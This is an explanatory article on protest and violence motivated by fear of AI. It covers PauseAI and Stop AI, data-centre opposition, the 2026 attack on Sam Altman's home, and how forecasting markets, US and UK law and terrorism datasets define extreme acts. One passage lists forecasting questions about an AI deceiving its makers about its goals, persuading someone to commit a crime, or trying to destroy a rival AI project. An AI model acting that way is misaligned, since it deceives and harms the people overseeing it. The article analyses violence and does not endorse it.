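# Radical protest and violence motivated by fear of AI: how such acts have been defined and whether they have occurred

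## Fear of advanced AI and the forms protest takes

The organised campaign to halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI) dates from 2023. By the end of 2026 it included petitions, marches and sit-ins at company offices, and it overlapped with a much larger movement of residents who oppose the data centres on which AI runs. Almost all of this activity is lawful. A small part is civil disobedience, meaning open, non-violent law-breaking for a cause, usually by people who accept arrest. A few people are accused of far more serious acts, including a man charged over the 10 April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Whether fear of advanced AI explains such an act depends on what the person feared, and people at the same march against AI often fear quite different things.

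### Three worries

Loss of control is the gravest of these fears. AI developers (the companies that build advanced AI, and the people who lead, fund or work for them) are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system at least as capable as a person at almost any task. A superintelligence would go beyond AGI and far outperform everyone. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, sets out the usual reasoning in its published proposal. An AI that can do AI research could improve its own design, and each new version could do the same, a process campaigners call recursive self-improvement. The step from AGI to superintelligence might therefore be short. The group argues that no experiment can prove that such a system will never want something that leads to human extinction, and that nobody will be able to turn it off once it exists.

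Researchers make the case more cautiously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, says many experts see a risk of extinction from "misaligned" superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It also lists misuse and instability between states as dangers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, acknowledged in the prospectus for its share sale that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their next generations without supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

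An AI that does exactly what its owner asks can still put people out of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of junior office jobs in fields such as law, finance and technology in one to five years. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites his forecast as one reason why people might come to resent the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from polling that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, generally because of more immediate concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

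Residents near data centres have a third, more local complaint. They object to higher power bills, the diversion of scarce water, and pollution, as Dawn's *Data centre protests held across US as backlash grows* reported in July 2026. TVN24's *Amerykanie w ponad 140 miejscach protestowali przeciwko centrom danych* also reported complaints about constant noise. A project in the desert of California's Imperial County could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. The industry says its water use is less significant than that of other industries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14% of Americans said they would support a data centre for the big technology firms' AI projects in their own community. An Emerson College poll put support for one nearby at 34% and opposition at 42%, so opinion is clearly hostile to local data centres, but how hostile is uncertain.

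### Why the worry matters for motive

An act has an AI-risk motive when the person acts mainly because they believe advanced AI may escape control or kill people on a vast scale. Anger over jobs or a local substation is not an AI-risk motive.

Two protests on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, illustrate the distinction. In San Francisco, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's headquarters, where speakers called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Members of Stop AI then blocked the front doors, and Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw police handcuff at least four people. In New York, police arrested several demonstrators outside the Nasdaq exchange. The organisers there complained mainly about billionaires' wealth, workers' livelihoods and the exposure of pension savings to an AI bubble, according to Common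 Dreams' *Stop the Tech Oligarchs*. A tally of "anti-AI arrests" would include both groups, but only the San Francisco arrests clearly belong in a count of acts motivated by AI risk. Slogans alone are weak evidence of motive, since one of the people arrested in New York demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development", as a San Francisco protester might have done.

A single organisation or person can also have mixed motives. Stop AI wants to prevent extinction, but its proposal mentions mass unemployment in the same sentence and also demands bans on AI-generated images and AI surveillance. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute announced a 2025 petition against superintelligence in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it listed economic displacement first among its concerns. This is why the test includes the word "chiefly", and why it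 will not settle some cases.

Fear of extinction from AI may also affect the choice of target. *Beyond Misuse* distinguishes this fear from every other grievance about AI because the harm has not happened yet. The fear depends on how credible the warning seems and whether lawful remedies look closed. Someone who acts on it might target whatever would delay AI most, such as supply chains, key staff or large computing sites, while someone angry about a data centre might target the local official who approved it. This argument rests on historical analogy and a few early cases and has not been tested against a dataset, so it is only a hypothesis.

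Violence planned with the help of AI is a separate subject from violence motivated by fear of it. Federal investigators said that the suspects in the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had used an AI chat program in their planning, and Finnish reports allege that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT before a school stabbing the same month. Using AI in this way is not evidence of whether an attacker feared it. An attacker could do both, but the motive would need separate evidence.

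### From petitions to violence

Petitions and ordinary politics are the mildest forms of protest. Hundreds of public figures, from Prince Harry to former Trump aide Steve Bannon, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban it permanently (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Marches are a step further, followed by blockades and trespass, in which protesters openly break the law.

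The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025, when members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. They refused a police offer to let them continue on the public pavement nearby. One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial. Her lawyers argued that the danger from advanced AI made the blockade necessary, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, and the judge then dismissed one of them on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began a seven-day jail term on 14 August and appears to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, as IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reported. Her motive is unusually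 clear because it was her defence at trial. Her act was minor civil disobedience, carried out openly, and nobody was hurt.

An extreme act lies outside both lawful protest and minor civil disobedience. Such acts fall into four classes.

- **Serious crime** covers grave offences such as arson, kidnapping or a credible threat to kill. Trespass and obstruction at the level of the OpenAI blockade fall short of it.
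- **Sabotage of compute** is deliberate damage to the chips, data centres or power supply that train and run AI, with the aim of stopping or slowing the work. A sit-down at the gate does no damage, and a thief who strips copper for money has a different aim. An intruder who breaks in only to prove that a site has poor security, a type that *Beyond Misuse* calls the "demonstrative attacker", commits a crime but not sabotage unless he or she also wrecks something.
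- **Attacks on developers** are acts of violence against people who lead, fund or work for a company that builds advanced AI, including attacks on their homes and workplaces. A councillor who votes for a data centre is not a developer, so shots fired at a councillor's house count as serious crime only.
- **Self-harm** means serious injury or death that protesters bring on themselves. Hunger strikes, such as the one that Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* described in November 2026, sit near the boundary.

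The classes describe what a person did, regardless of motive. Setting fire to a data centre would be sabotage of compute whether the arsonist feared superintelligence or objected to the noise from the site. The same act can also belong to two classes. For example, setting fire to an executive's house is both a serious crime and an attack on a developer.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two groups with similar names dominate the part of the movement that worries about extinction. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, inspired by an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published two months earlier. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The group asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems" (Transformer, *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*), and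 its British branch wants that pause to be global and to last until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training.

People who join a PauseAI protest pledge to avoid all physical and verbal aggression and to obey local, regional and national law. PauseAI adds in its code of conduct that violence "is the quickest way to undermine our message". The pledge to obey the law also rules out sabotage and even a peaceful blockade.

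Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out", and they started Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI demands much more than a pause. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and disband the companies that exist only to build such models. It also wants officials to track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons.

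Stop AI bases its plan on a study of civil resistance which, on the group's reading, found that peaceful movements nearly always win once they engage 3.5% of a country's population. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. About 20 people attended the group's press conference on Kaufmyn's sentence in June 2026.

Stop AI rejects violence as categorically as PauseAI does. The group writes in its proposal, "We will never turn violent," and promises to condemn anyone who does. An organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refuses to work with activists who have other plans. However, Stop AI accepts nonviolent law-breaking, and its proposal neither permits nor forbids damage to property. PauseAI's pledge to obey the law rules out such damage.

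Late in 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which, Goldman reported, he suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI later announced that it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its new leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence". Police nevertheless arrested Reichstadter and three other people at the blockade of Anthropic in November 2026, so a group's statement about who belongs to it may not show who acts alongside it.

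### The size of lawful protest

Marches about advanced AI are growing from a very low base. In London in February 2026, about 300 people at the peak marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and one organiser put the day's total at 500, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, by the organiser's count. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported about 400 at a second march there on 11 July, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* repeated the San Francisco Chronicle's lower figure. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that PauseAI's British branch drew hundreds more in London in the autumn. Attendance at these events adds up to perhaps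 one or two thousand for the year, and some people surely came to more than one.

Wider coalitions draw similar crowds. On 5 December hundreds of people joined a London march led by Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against present harms from AI, with support from Amnesty International. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) described a crowd that included opponents of data centres and people carrying banners that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

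The movement against data centres is bigger than all of these. On 18 July 2026 its organisers counted protests in 142 places across 42 US states. Online footage suggests that most drew a few dozen people, which implies several thousand in total that day. The movement has also led to more arrests. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 in the United States from January to the start of August. One was of a man in Hobart, Indiana, who had refused to identify himself before speaking at a public meeting. On 10 August police arrested 13 people in the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, where students were protesting about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in elections, according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). Peaceful trespass over AI is now fairly common, and most of it has little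 to do with extinction.

Extreme acts are rare compared with any of these numbers. *Beyond Misuse* counts less than a handful of alleged attackers acting on any grievance about AI, and *You can't trust violence*, by an AI-safety advocate, describes the April 2026 attack as the first violence in the name of AI safety. Both judgements date from soon after that attack.

A rate of violence calculated from march attendance would still be misleading. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI wrote that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public online forum over about two years but had attended none of its events. If that is right, he belonged to the far larger, uncounted group of people who read about the danger of AI but never join a march.

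## How forecasting questions define an extreme act

Counting extreme acts requires deciding what qualifies as one. Forecasters have been unusually explicit about this because they must state in advance which events would make the answer to a question yes. Most of the questions about violence by AI's opponents are on Manifold, a website where anyone can post a question and users bet on the answer with play money called mana. A share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price serves as the probability. A price of a quarter of a mana means 25%.

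### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle a forecasting question as yes or no, and forecasts can't be scored consistently without them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.5625 if the answer is yes and 0.0625 if it is no. If the question is "Will opponents of AI turn violent this year?" and somebody smashes a window at an AI company, one judge may call that violence and another may call it vandalism, so the same forecast could receive either score.

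*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates ambiguous questions from "misaligned" ones, which are clear but miss what the person asking cares about. Its example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. The meaning of "regularly", and even of "restaurant", was unclear, so an arbiter had to decide. A market on a North Korean missile launch was misaligned. The launch took place, but the market settled as no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not give it.

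In a forecasting question about violence, the term "extremist attack" is ambiguous, while a rule that requires a conviction is clear but would miss an attacker who dies or escapes. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, writes that forecasters can either accept that each of them means something slightly different or spend a great deal of effort on definitions, and he likes neither option.

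Even a carefully worded question needs someone to rule on cases the wording doesn't cover. Kalshi, a prediction market, has a staff member decide, while its rival Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency vote and takes currency from voters on the losing side, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. On Manifold, the question's author usually decides. *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends following a question's intent when its wording is ambiguous, but that works only if the question's author had a clear intent.

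### Attacks on data centres

Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in Time that governments enforcing a treaty on AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky is a writer who has long warned that AI will cause human extinction. Under the original rules, an attack on an "AI-aligned" data centre would resolve the question as yes, but minor vandalism or damage from a protest did not count.

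Traders then asked about awkward cases, and the author's replies became part of the rules. Only physical attacks count, although a cyberattack that made the servers overheat and catch fire would qualify. A thwarted attack counts if the intention is clear, for example if intruders break in but are stopped before they destroy any equipment. A lone attacker must have had a realistic chance of doing serious damage. Someone who only shoots at the building does not qualify, even if a bullet hits a person. The threshold therefore depends much more on the damage an attack could have done to the data centre than on the damage it did.

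The attackers must want to oppose AI development, but any reason for opposing it counts, and the rules do not specify what evidence would prove this motive. The author wrote that the question would resolve as yes if a mob broke in with axes because they hated OpenAI's GPT-5 model.

Two events in April 2026 tested these rules. On 6 April an airstrike damaged a computing centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported Iran's AI work. Some traders said this met the description word for word, while others replied that the strike had nothing to do with fear of AI. The author agreed with the second group about fear, but said the question was broader and that the strike did oppose AI development, "just specifically Iranian AI development". By 17 April the author had not decided whether the strike counted.

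The other event was the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's offices. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, federal charges describe a firebomb thrown at the house and an attempt to set fire to the headquarters, with nobody hurt. A week after the arrest, the question's author called the motive "definite", based on their own reading of a blog attributed to the suspect, but ruled that the means did not qualify. The means were an odd ground for the ruling, since neither a house nor an office is a data centre.

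On 19 April 2026 the price of yes shares was 89%. Traders had bought them because of the airstrike on Tehran, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance that activists will attack a data centre.

Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked* has much tighter rules. At least half of the site's computing must verifiably involve AI. The attack must stop operations for more than 24 hours, destroy hardware or cause damage that costs over $50,000 to repair. The attacker can remain unidentified, but there must be evidence, such as a manifesto or a digital trail, that the aim was to limit the "risks of AI", and wide agreement on this in reputable news reports or among experts.

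That last phrase is too broad, because the rules list job displacement and data privacy among the risks. Sabotage by someone angry about job losses would resolve the question as yes, even without an AI-risk motive. The price was 25% on 14 October 2025.

The same event can get opposite answers under the two sets of rules. If guards caught a team with explosives at the door of the server room, the answer would be yes under the question about opposing AI and no under the one about the "risks of AI". If a single intruder smashed one server and left a manifesto, the answers would probably be reversed.

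Two related questions on Manifold do not consider the attacker's motive. *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* requires an explosive to detonate on the site, so a missile fired by a state would count, but foiled plots and ordinary arson would not. Its probability was 7% on 13 June 2026. *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?* was at 68% on 9 May 2026. After a trader pointed to a damaged data centre in Ukraine, its creator rewrote the rules to exclude strikes that are part of a wider war and offered to repay people who lost mana through the change. A trader suggested relying on the attacker's stated reason instead, but the creator did not adopt the idea. In April 2026 traders were arguing about Tehran on this question too.

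### Attacks on chief executives and on OpenAI

Manifold's *Will there be an assassination attempt on a CEO* covers "any deliberate action intended to kill" the head of a major AI laboratory. The list of laboratories began with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and can grow to five. News agencies, police reports or the company must confirm the attempt. A trader asked about Elon Musk's statement that two people had tried to kill him, and was told that a claim by the alleged victim is not enough.

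The Manifold question's rules don't require a particular motive. One user asked whether domestic violence would count, and the rules don't exclude it. They don't require an injury either, since the question covers attempts. But they don't specify where an attempt begins, and one trader expected the answer to depend on the difference between a "thwarted plan" and a "failed attempt". The market price was 47% on 1 July 2025 and 46% on 14 December 2025, both before the firebombing of Altman's home. Whether that attack meets the criteria depends on whether the attacker meant to kill Altman, rather than to frighten him or damage the house.

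Manifold's *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?* has the strictest criteria of the questions about attacks on developers. It requires an organised terrorist operation against OpenAI's research facilities, data centres or other key infrastructure, and the terrorists must explicitly name OpenAI as their target. Sabotage and cyberattacks qualify, but espionage does not. The attack need not succeed, but it must kill at least one OpenAI employee. The author would also accept the death of a contracted security guard.

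The stated intent concerns only the choice of target, so the attackers' grievance doesn't matter. A group that attacked OpenAI over a war would count, as would one that feared extinction. A lone attacker would not count, even after killing an employee, because the operation has to be organised. This is a serious gap if the most likely attacker is an individual who reads about AI at home.

The price was 26% on 19 April 2026, nine days after the attack on Altman's home. That looks far too high for the chance of an organised attack with a stated target and a death within little more than eight months. Traders may have bet based on the title without reading the rules closely.

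### Activists and arrests

Some questions restrict who the attacker can be. Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* applies only to people who had "publicly and persistently" argued for AI safety or for slowing AI before the incident. It is unclear whether the forum posts that PauseAI attributed to the suspect in the April attack would meet this criterion.

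The activist must deliberately cause a disaster to slow AI down, and an AI system must be a necessary cause of the harm. Using an AI to cripple a power grid to alarm governments would fit, but wrecking a data centre would not unless an AI system then caused the catastrophic harm. The disaster must also kill at least ten people, cause at least $1 billion in direct losses or receive an official designation, for instance as a significant cyber incident. A plot that fails to cause such a disaster does not count.

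Its standard of proof is the strictest of all. Slowing AI must have been a primary purpose, and "general anti-tech sentiment is not enough". A final conviction or guilty plea, an official investigation, or a confession backed by forensic evidence and three independent news outlets can establish this motive. The evidence should arrive within 12 months of the incident. Even Wynd Kaufmyn's misdemeanour trial ended about 16 months after the blockade of OpenAI's doors. A final conviction for killing ten people would almost certainly take longer than a year, so in practice the answer would depend on a confession or an official report.

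On 24 November 2025, the Manifold question had two traders and a probability of 16%. By mid-December it had been retitled *AI safety activist causes AI catastrophe to slow development before 2040?*, without the word "significant", but the rules still included the $1 billion threshold.

Manifold's *Will someone be arrested for a felony offense* is the closest match to the class of serious crime. It covers felonies "in the name of AI safety" in the United States before 2026. A felony is the more serious category of crime in US law. The question requires an arrest and a felony charge, but not a conviction. Attacks on AI systems and leaks of secret documents about AI safety count, as do attempts that are themselves felonies.

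This question also has the fullest list of evidence about motive, including a manifesto, messages in which the person planned the crime, testimony from friends, and a history of involvement in AI safety, such as membership of a group or attendance at conferences. That history is much weaker evidence, since it shows what a person believed but not why they committed a particular crime. The question's price was 15% on 13 September 2025, and its deadline passed more than three months before the attack on Altman's home.

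### Self-harm and the resolution council

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned a list of several hundred forecasting questions about AI, which Sempere, David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin published as *AI safety forecasting questions*. Public records can't settle many of the questions, so a panel called the "resolution council" would make a subjective judgement where no other source exists. One question is whether the council will know of an event that, in its judgement, demonstrates that an AI system has deceived its makers about its goals.

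The council could also answer with a probability. For example, a question about whether an AI will persuade someone to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes would resolve to the council's estimate of the probability that this had happened. If the council said 70%, a forecast of 60% would have a squared error of 0.01, and a forecast of 90% would have a squared error of 0.04. This approach would suit questions about motive, where the evidence is often suggestive but incomplete. The drawback, as Gil notes of arbiters in general, is that forecasters have to predict what the council will think as well as what will happen.

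The list has no question about desperate acts by people who fear AI, such as attacking a developer, sabotaging a data centre or harming themselves. A section on how people worried about extinction might get things wrong covers scandals at AI organisations, grants that backfire and safety tests that offend the companies. Other questions are about when the first protest against AI with more than 10,000 participants will take place in the United States or the European Union, and whether an AI will try to destroy a rival AI project.

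The nearest question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, is *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. It covers accidents that kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion, not acts by opponents of AI.

A Manifold user's 2023 question, *How many months until the first human commits suicide*, concerns a death "due to fears from AI". The fear must be the primary reason for the death, and it must be clear that the person would probably not have died otherwise. The fear must also concern the future consequences of advanced AI, so a death caused by an existing AI product does not count. Any worry about future AI is enough, including one about unemployment, so the question is broader than one limited to AI-risk motives.

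The question requires that the person would otherwise have lived, which is nearly impossible to establish. A letter may show what someone feared, but suicide usually has several causes, and no document can show what would have happened without one of them. The rules also exclude any death that results from the market itself. Such a death would be an extreme case of a problem Gil describes, in which a question gives people a reason to bring about the event it measures. The question does not count hunger strikes or non-fatal injuries.

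### What the prices measure

Prediction market prices for an attack on a data centre have ranged from 7% to 89%, mostly because the questions had different rules and deadlines. The high prices are for questions where a military strike might count. None of these prices is an estimate of how likely AI's opponents are to commit sabotage.

The markets are also small. Three people had traded on the bombing question, 17 on the one about the "risks of AI" and 21 on the one about opposing AI. The busiest, about chief executives, had 147 traders. Manifold states that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers all its questions and is weak evidence of accuracy in markets with so few traders, who cannot exchange their winnings for money.

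A good track record would not show that a forecaster is right about such events either, because they are rare. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then a forecaster who always says 0% scores slightly better than one who correctly says 2%. Similarly, somebody who had always dismissed the chance of violence over AI would have looked like an excellent forecaster until April 2026.

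### A fire at the fence

A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose somebody sets fire to the fence of an AI data centre at night. The fire hurts nobody, the servers keep running and the repair costs $5,000. Police find an unsigned note saying AI will cause human extinction, but no suspect. If we ignore their deadlines, the Manifold rules give these answers.

| Question | Answer | Why | What would make it yes |
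|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre attacked to oppose AI | Probably no | A fence fire has little chance of crippling the site | The arsonist gets inside with the means to wreck the servers, even if guards step in |
| Data centre attacked over the "risks of AI" | No | The damage is below every threshold | The repair costs $60,000 and experts accept the note as genuine |
| AI data centre bombed | No | Arson without explosives does not count | A home-made bomb goes off at the fence |
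| Attempt to kill a chief executive | No | Nobody tried to kill one | The executive is on the site and the arsonist means to kill him or her |
| Terrorist attack on OpenAI | No | No organised group, no stated target and no death | An organised group names OpenAI, attacks its site and kills an employee |
| Catastrophe caused by an activist | No | No AI system caused the harm, and the culprit is unknown | Only a completely different event |
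| Felony arrest in the name of AI safety | No | Police have arrested nobody | Prosecutors charge the writer of the note with felony arson |

The note's value as evidence depends on the question. It might be enough to prove motive on the question about the "risks of AI", which doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker. On the activist question, it is almost useless until investigators know who wrote it. It is irrelevant to the bombing and chief-executive questions, and would matter to the OpenAI question only if it named the company. An unsigned note may also be false. A neighbour angry about noise could have written it to mislead the police, or an opponent of the campaigners to discredit them.

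Severity is just as much of a problem. If the fence had cost more, the answer to the question about the "risks of AI" would have changed from no to yes, even though the arsonist's actions and intentions were the same. The answer to the question about opposing AI depends on how much harm the arsonist could have done, not on the cost of the fence.

A resolution council would not need either threshold, because it could weigh the note, the site and the pattern of other fires and report, say, a 60% chance that fear of extinction was the main motive. That figure would be only as reliable as the panel's judgment, but the case would stay in the record, marked as doubtful.

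The fire is an extreme act, but all of these questions could resolve "no" even if ten such fires happened in a year, each with a note and no arrest.

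## How law and terrorism research define it

Definitions of political violence differ between countries, between agencies of the same government and among social scientists, according to *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*. For attacks on AI developers or their equipment, the main disagreements are over whether property damage is enough, whether the attacker must mean to kill, and whom the attacker must be trying to frighten.

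### Domestic terrorism in US law

Congress defined domestic terrorism in October 2001, in legislation passed after the 11 September attacks. An act must meet all three elements of the definition, which is in title 18, section 2331(5) of the U.S. Code (2009).

To count as domestic terrorism under US federal law, an act must be dangerous to human life and break federal or state criminal law. Nobody has to die, but damage to property counts only if it puts people at risk, as a fire in an occupied building would. Wrecking an empty server room with a hammer would probably not qualify. The same section of the law defines international terrorism as involving "violent acts or acts dangerous to human life", while the domestic definition includes only acts dangerous to human life.

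The act must also "appear to be intended" to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. Because the intent need only be apparent, the circumstances of an act can satisfy this requirement without a confession.

This element fits attacks on governments better than attacks on private companies. Killing an AI executive to force Congress to ban superintelligence would meet it. If the killer wanted to frighten other AI engineers into resigning, the answer would depend on whether a few thousand engineers are a "civilian population", a term the section leaves undefined. A saboteur who wanted only to delay a company's next model, not to frighten anyone, might fall outside the definition. This matters because, as *Beyond Misuse* suggests, people who fear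 extinction may choose targets for the delay an attack would cause.

Finally, the act must occur mainly within US territory.

No federal provision expressly makes domestic terrorism a crime, as Berris and Foster explained in *Domestic Terrorism* (2021), a report for Congress. Prosecutors therefore cannot charge anyone with it under this section and rely on other laws against violent and destructive conduct. An attacker could meet every element of the definition and go to prison for decades without a terrorism conviction, so a count of those convictions would miss the case.

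The definition still has practical effects. Federal magistrate judges can normally authorise searches only in their own districts, but the rules of criminal procedure lift that limit for investigations of domestic terrorism as defined in section 2331.

At sentencing, courts apply the narrower definition of a "federal crime of terrorism" in section 2332b(g)(5). The offence must be one of those listed there, which include arson of property used in interstate commerce. The offender must also have calculated it to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against something a government did, so an act meant only to frighten the public does not qualify.

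If a judge finds that an offence involved such a crime, the federal sentencing guidelines recommend far more prison time. They add 12 levels to the offence's score, raise it to 32 if it is still lower, and put the offender in the worst category of criminal record. For a first-time arsonist, they then recommend at least 17 and a half years before any reduction for a guilty plea. Federal law sets a sentence of five to 20 years for arson of commercial property that injures nobody. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, but the sentence for the same fire could fall near either end of that range, depending on whether the arsonist wanted to put pressure on a government.

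The FBI's definition is broader. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, quotes it as covering unlawful force against "persons or property" to coerce a government, the civilian population "or any segment thereof". Under that wording, wrecking an empty server room or frightening engineers could count as terrorism. *Domestic Terror Across State Lines*, a law journal article, suggests that the lack of a consistent federal definition may largely explain why officials have prosecuted white supremacist violence unevenly.

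### Serious damage to property in British law

British law covers sabotage much more clearly. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Terrorism* guidance sets out five kinds of action from the Terrorism Act 2000, any of which can qualify:

- serious violence against a person
- serious damage to property
- endangering the life of someone other than the person who acts
- creating a serious risk to public health or safety
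- action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system

The person must also intend to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it, and must do so to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Threatening such an action counts as well as carrying it out.

The earlier British definition of terrorism required violence. In its explanatory notes, *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000), the Home Office wrote that the new definition was meant to cover acts that are not violent in themselves but can devastate a modern society, such as interfering with power or water supplies. A data centre is an electronic system that depends on a power supply, so sabotaging one easily fits the definition if the saboteur also wanted to influence a government or intimidate the public.

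In Britain, an attack with firearms or explosives can count as terrorism even if it is not meant to influence the government or intimidate the public. The Home Office gave the assassination of "key individuals" as the reason for this exception. Shooting an AI executive to advance an ideological cause would therefore be terrorism in Britain even without such an aim, but it might not meet the definition in the United States.

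The British definition is broad enough that a protest group could be subject to terrorism powers even if it only ever damaged property. Ministers can ban an organisation concerned in domestic terrorism, which makes membership a crime, and police can arrest a suspected terrorist before they have enough evidence to charge a particular offence. The damage would still have to be "serious" and serve the required aim, so a broken window would not count.

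### Definitions used by researchers

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), a study of anti-AI violence by Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a narrower definition. It counts an act as terrorism if non-state actors use violence, intend to kill, and pursue a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider audience, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

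CSIS found that two attacks in April 2026 met this definition, one on Altman's home and the other a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. Both findings depend on an intent to kill that no court has established. The man accused of attacking Altman's home has pleaded not guilty to charges including two counts of attempted murder. Police had made no arrest in the Indianapolis shooting by late October.

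Requiring an intent to kill separates attempted murder from vandalism. CSIS, for example, treats the destruction of more than 240 AI-equipped licence-plate cameras in the United States as vandalism. But the definition also excludes many of the people most likely to attack equipment. Mauro Lubrano, who studies violence against technology at the University of Bath, writes in *Stop the Machines* (2025) that anti-technology anarchists tend to avoid lethal violence and instead attack infrastructure, research centres and technology companies.

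The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) includes such attacks. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, built it from news reports, and it holds more than 200,000 incidents. Under the rules in START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an incident must be intentional, must involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and must be the work of non-state actors. Violence against property is enough. The incident must then meet at least two of three further criteria:

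1. The attackers have a political, economic, religious or social goal.
2. There is evidence that they wanted to coerce, intimidate or send a message to an audience beyond the immediate victims.
3. The act falls outside legitimate warfare.

A peacetime attack on an AI company meets the criterion about warfare, so it needs to meet only one of the other two. A saboteur who secretly delayed a model to save humanity could therefore qualify on the basis of that social goal, although the US statute might not cover them.

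Crimes committed purely for profit or from an "idiosyncratic personal motive" unrelated to wider social change fail the criterion about goals, so they count only if they meet the other two. The GTD also requires attackers to be "out the door", meaning on their way to carry out the attack. If police arrest somebody who has only bought supplies or watched a building, the case does not count. Threats that nobody acts on do not count either, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When researchers are unsure whether an incident is terrorism, they can include it and mark it as doubtful.

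START's newer dataset on the United States uses the same definition of terrorism but a lower threshold for plots. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2025) counts a foiled plot if the planner took a step towards the crime, such as acquiring a weapon or researching a target. The dataset codes property crime separately and includes arson by people who knew a building was empty. Including such arson seems to conflict with the codebook's definition of targeted violence, which requires acts dangerous to human life.

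The definitions treat three kinds of act very differently from the broad idea of an extreme act.

| Definition | Sabotage with no intent to kill | Threat with no further action | Serious self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US domestic terrorism | Only if it endangers life | No | No, unless it is also a crime that endangers life |
| UK Terrorism Act | Yes, if the damage or disruption is serious | Yes | No, if only the protester's life is in danger |
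| CSIS | No | No | No, on a natural reading |
| GTD | Yes | No | Unlikely, since the force must be illegal |
| START's US dataset | Yes, as property crime | No | Unlikely, for the same reason |

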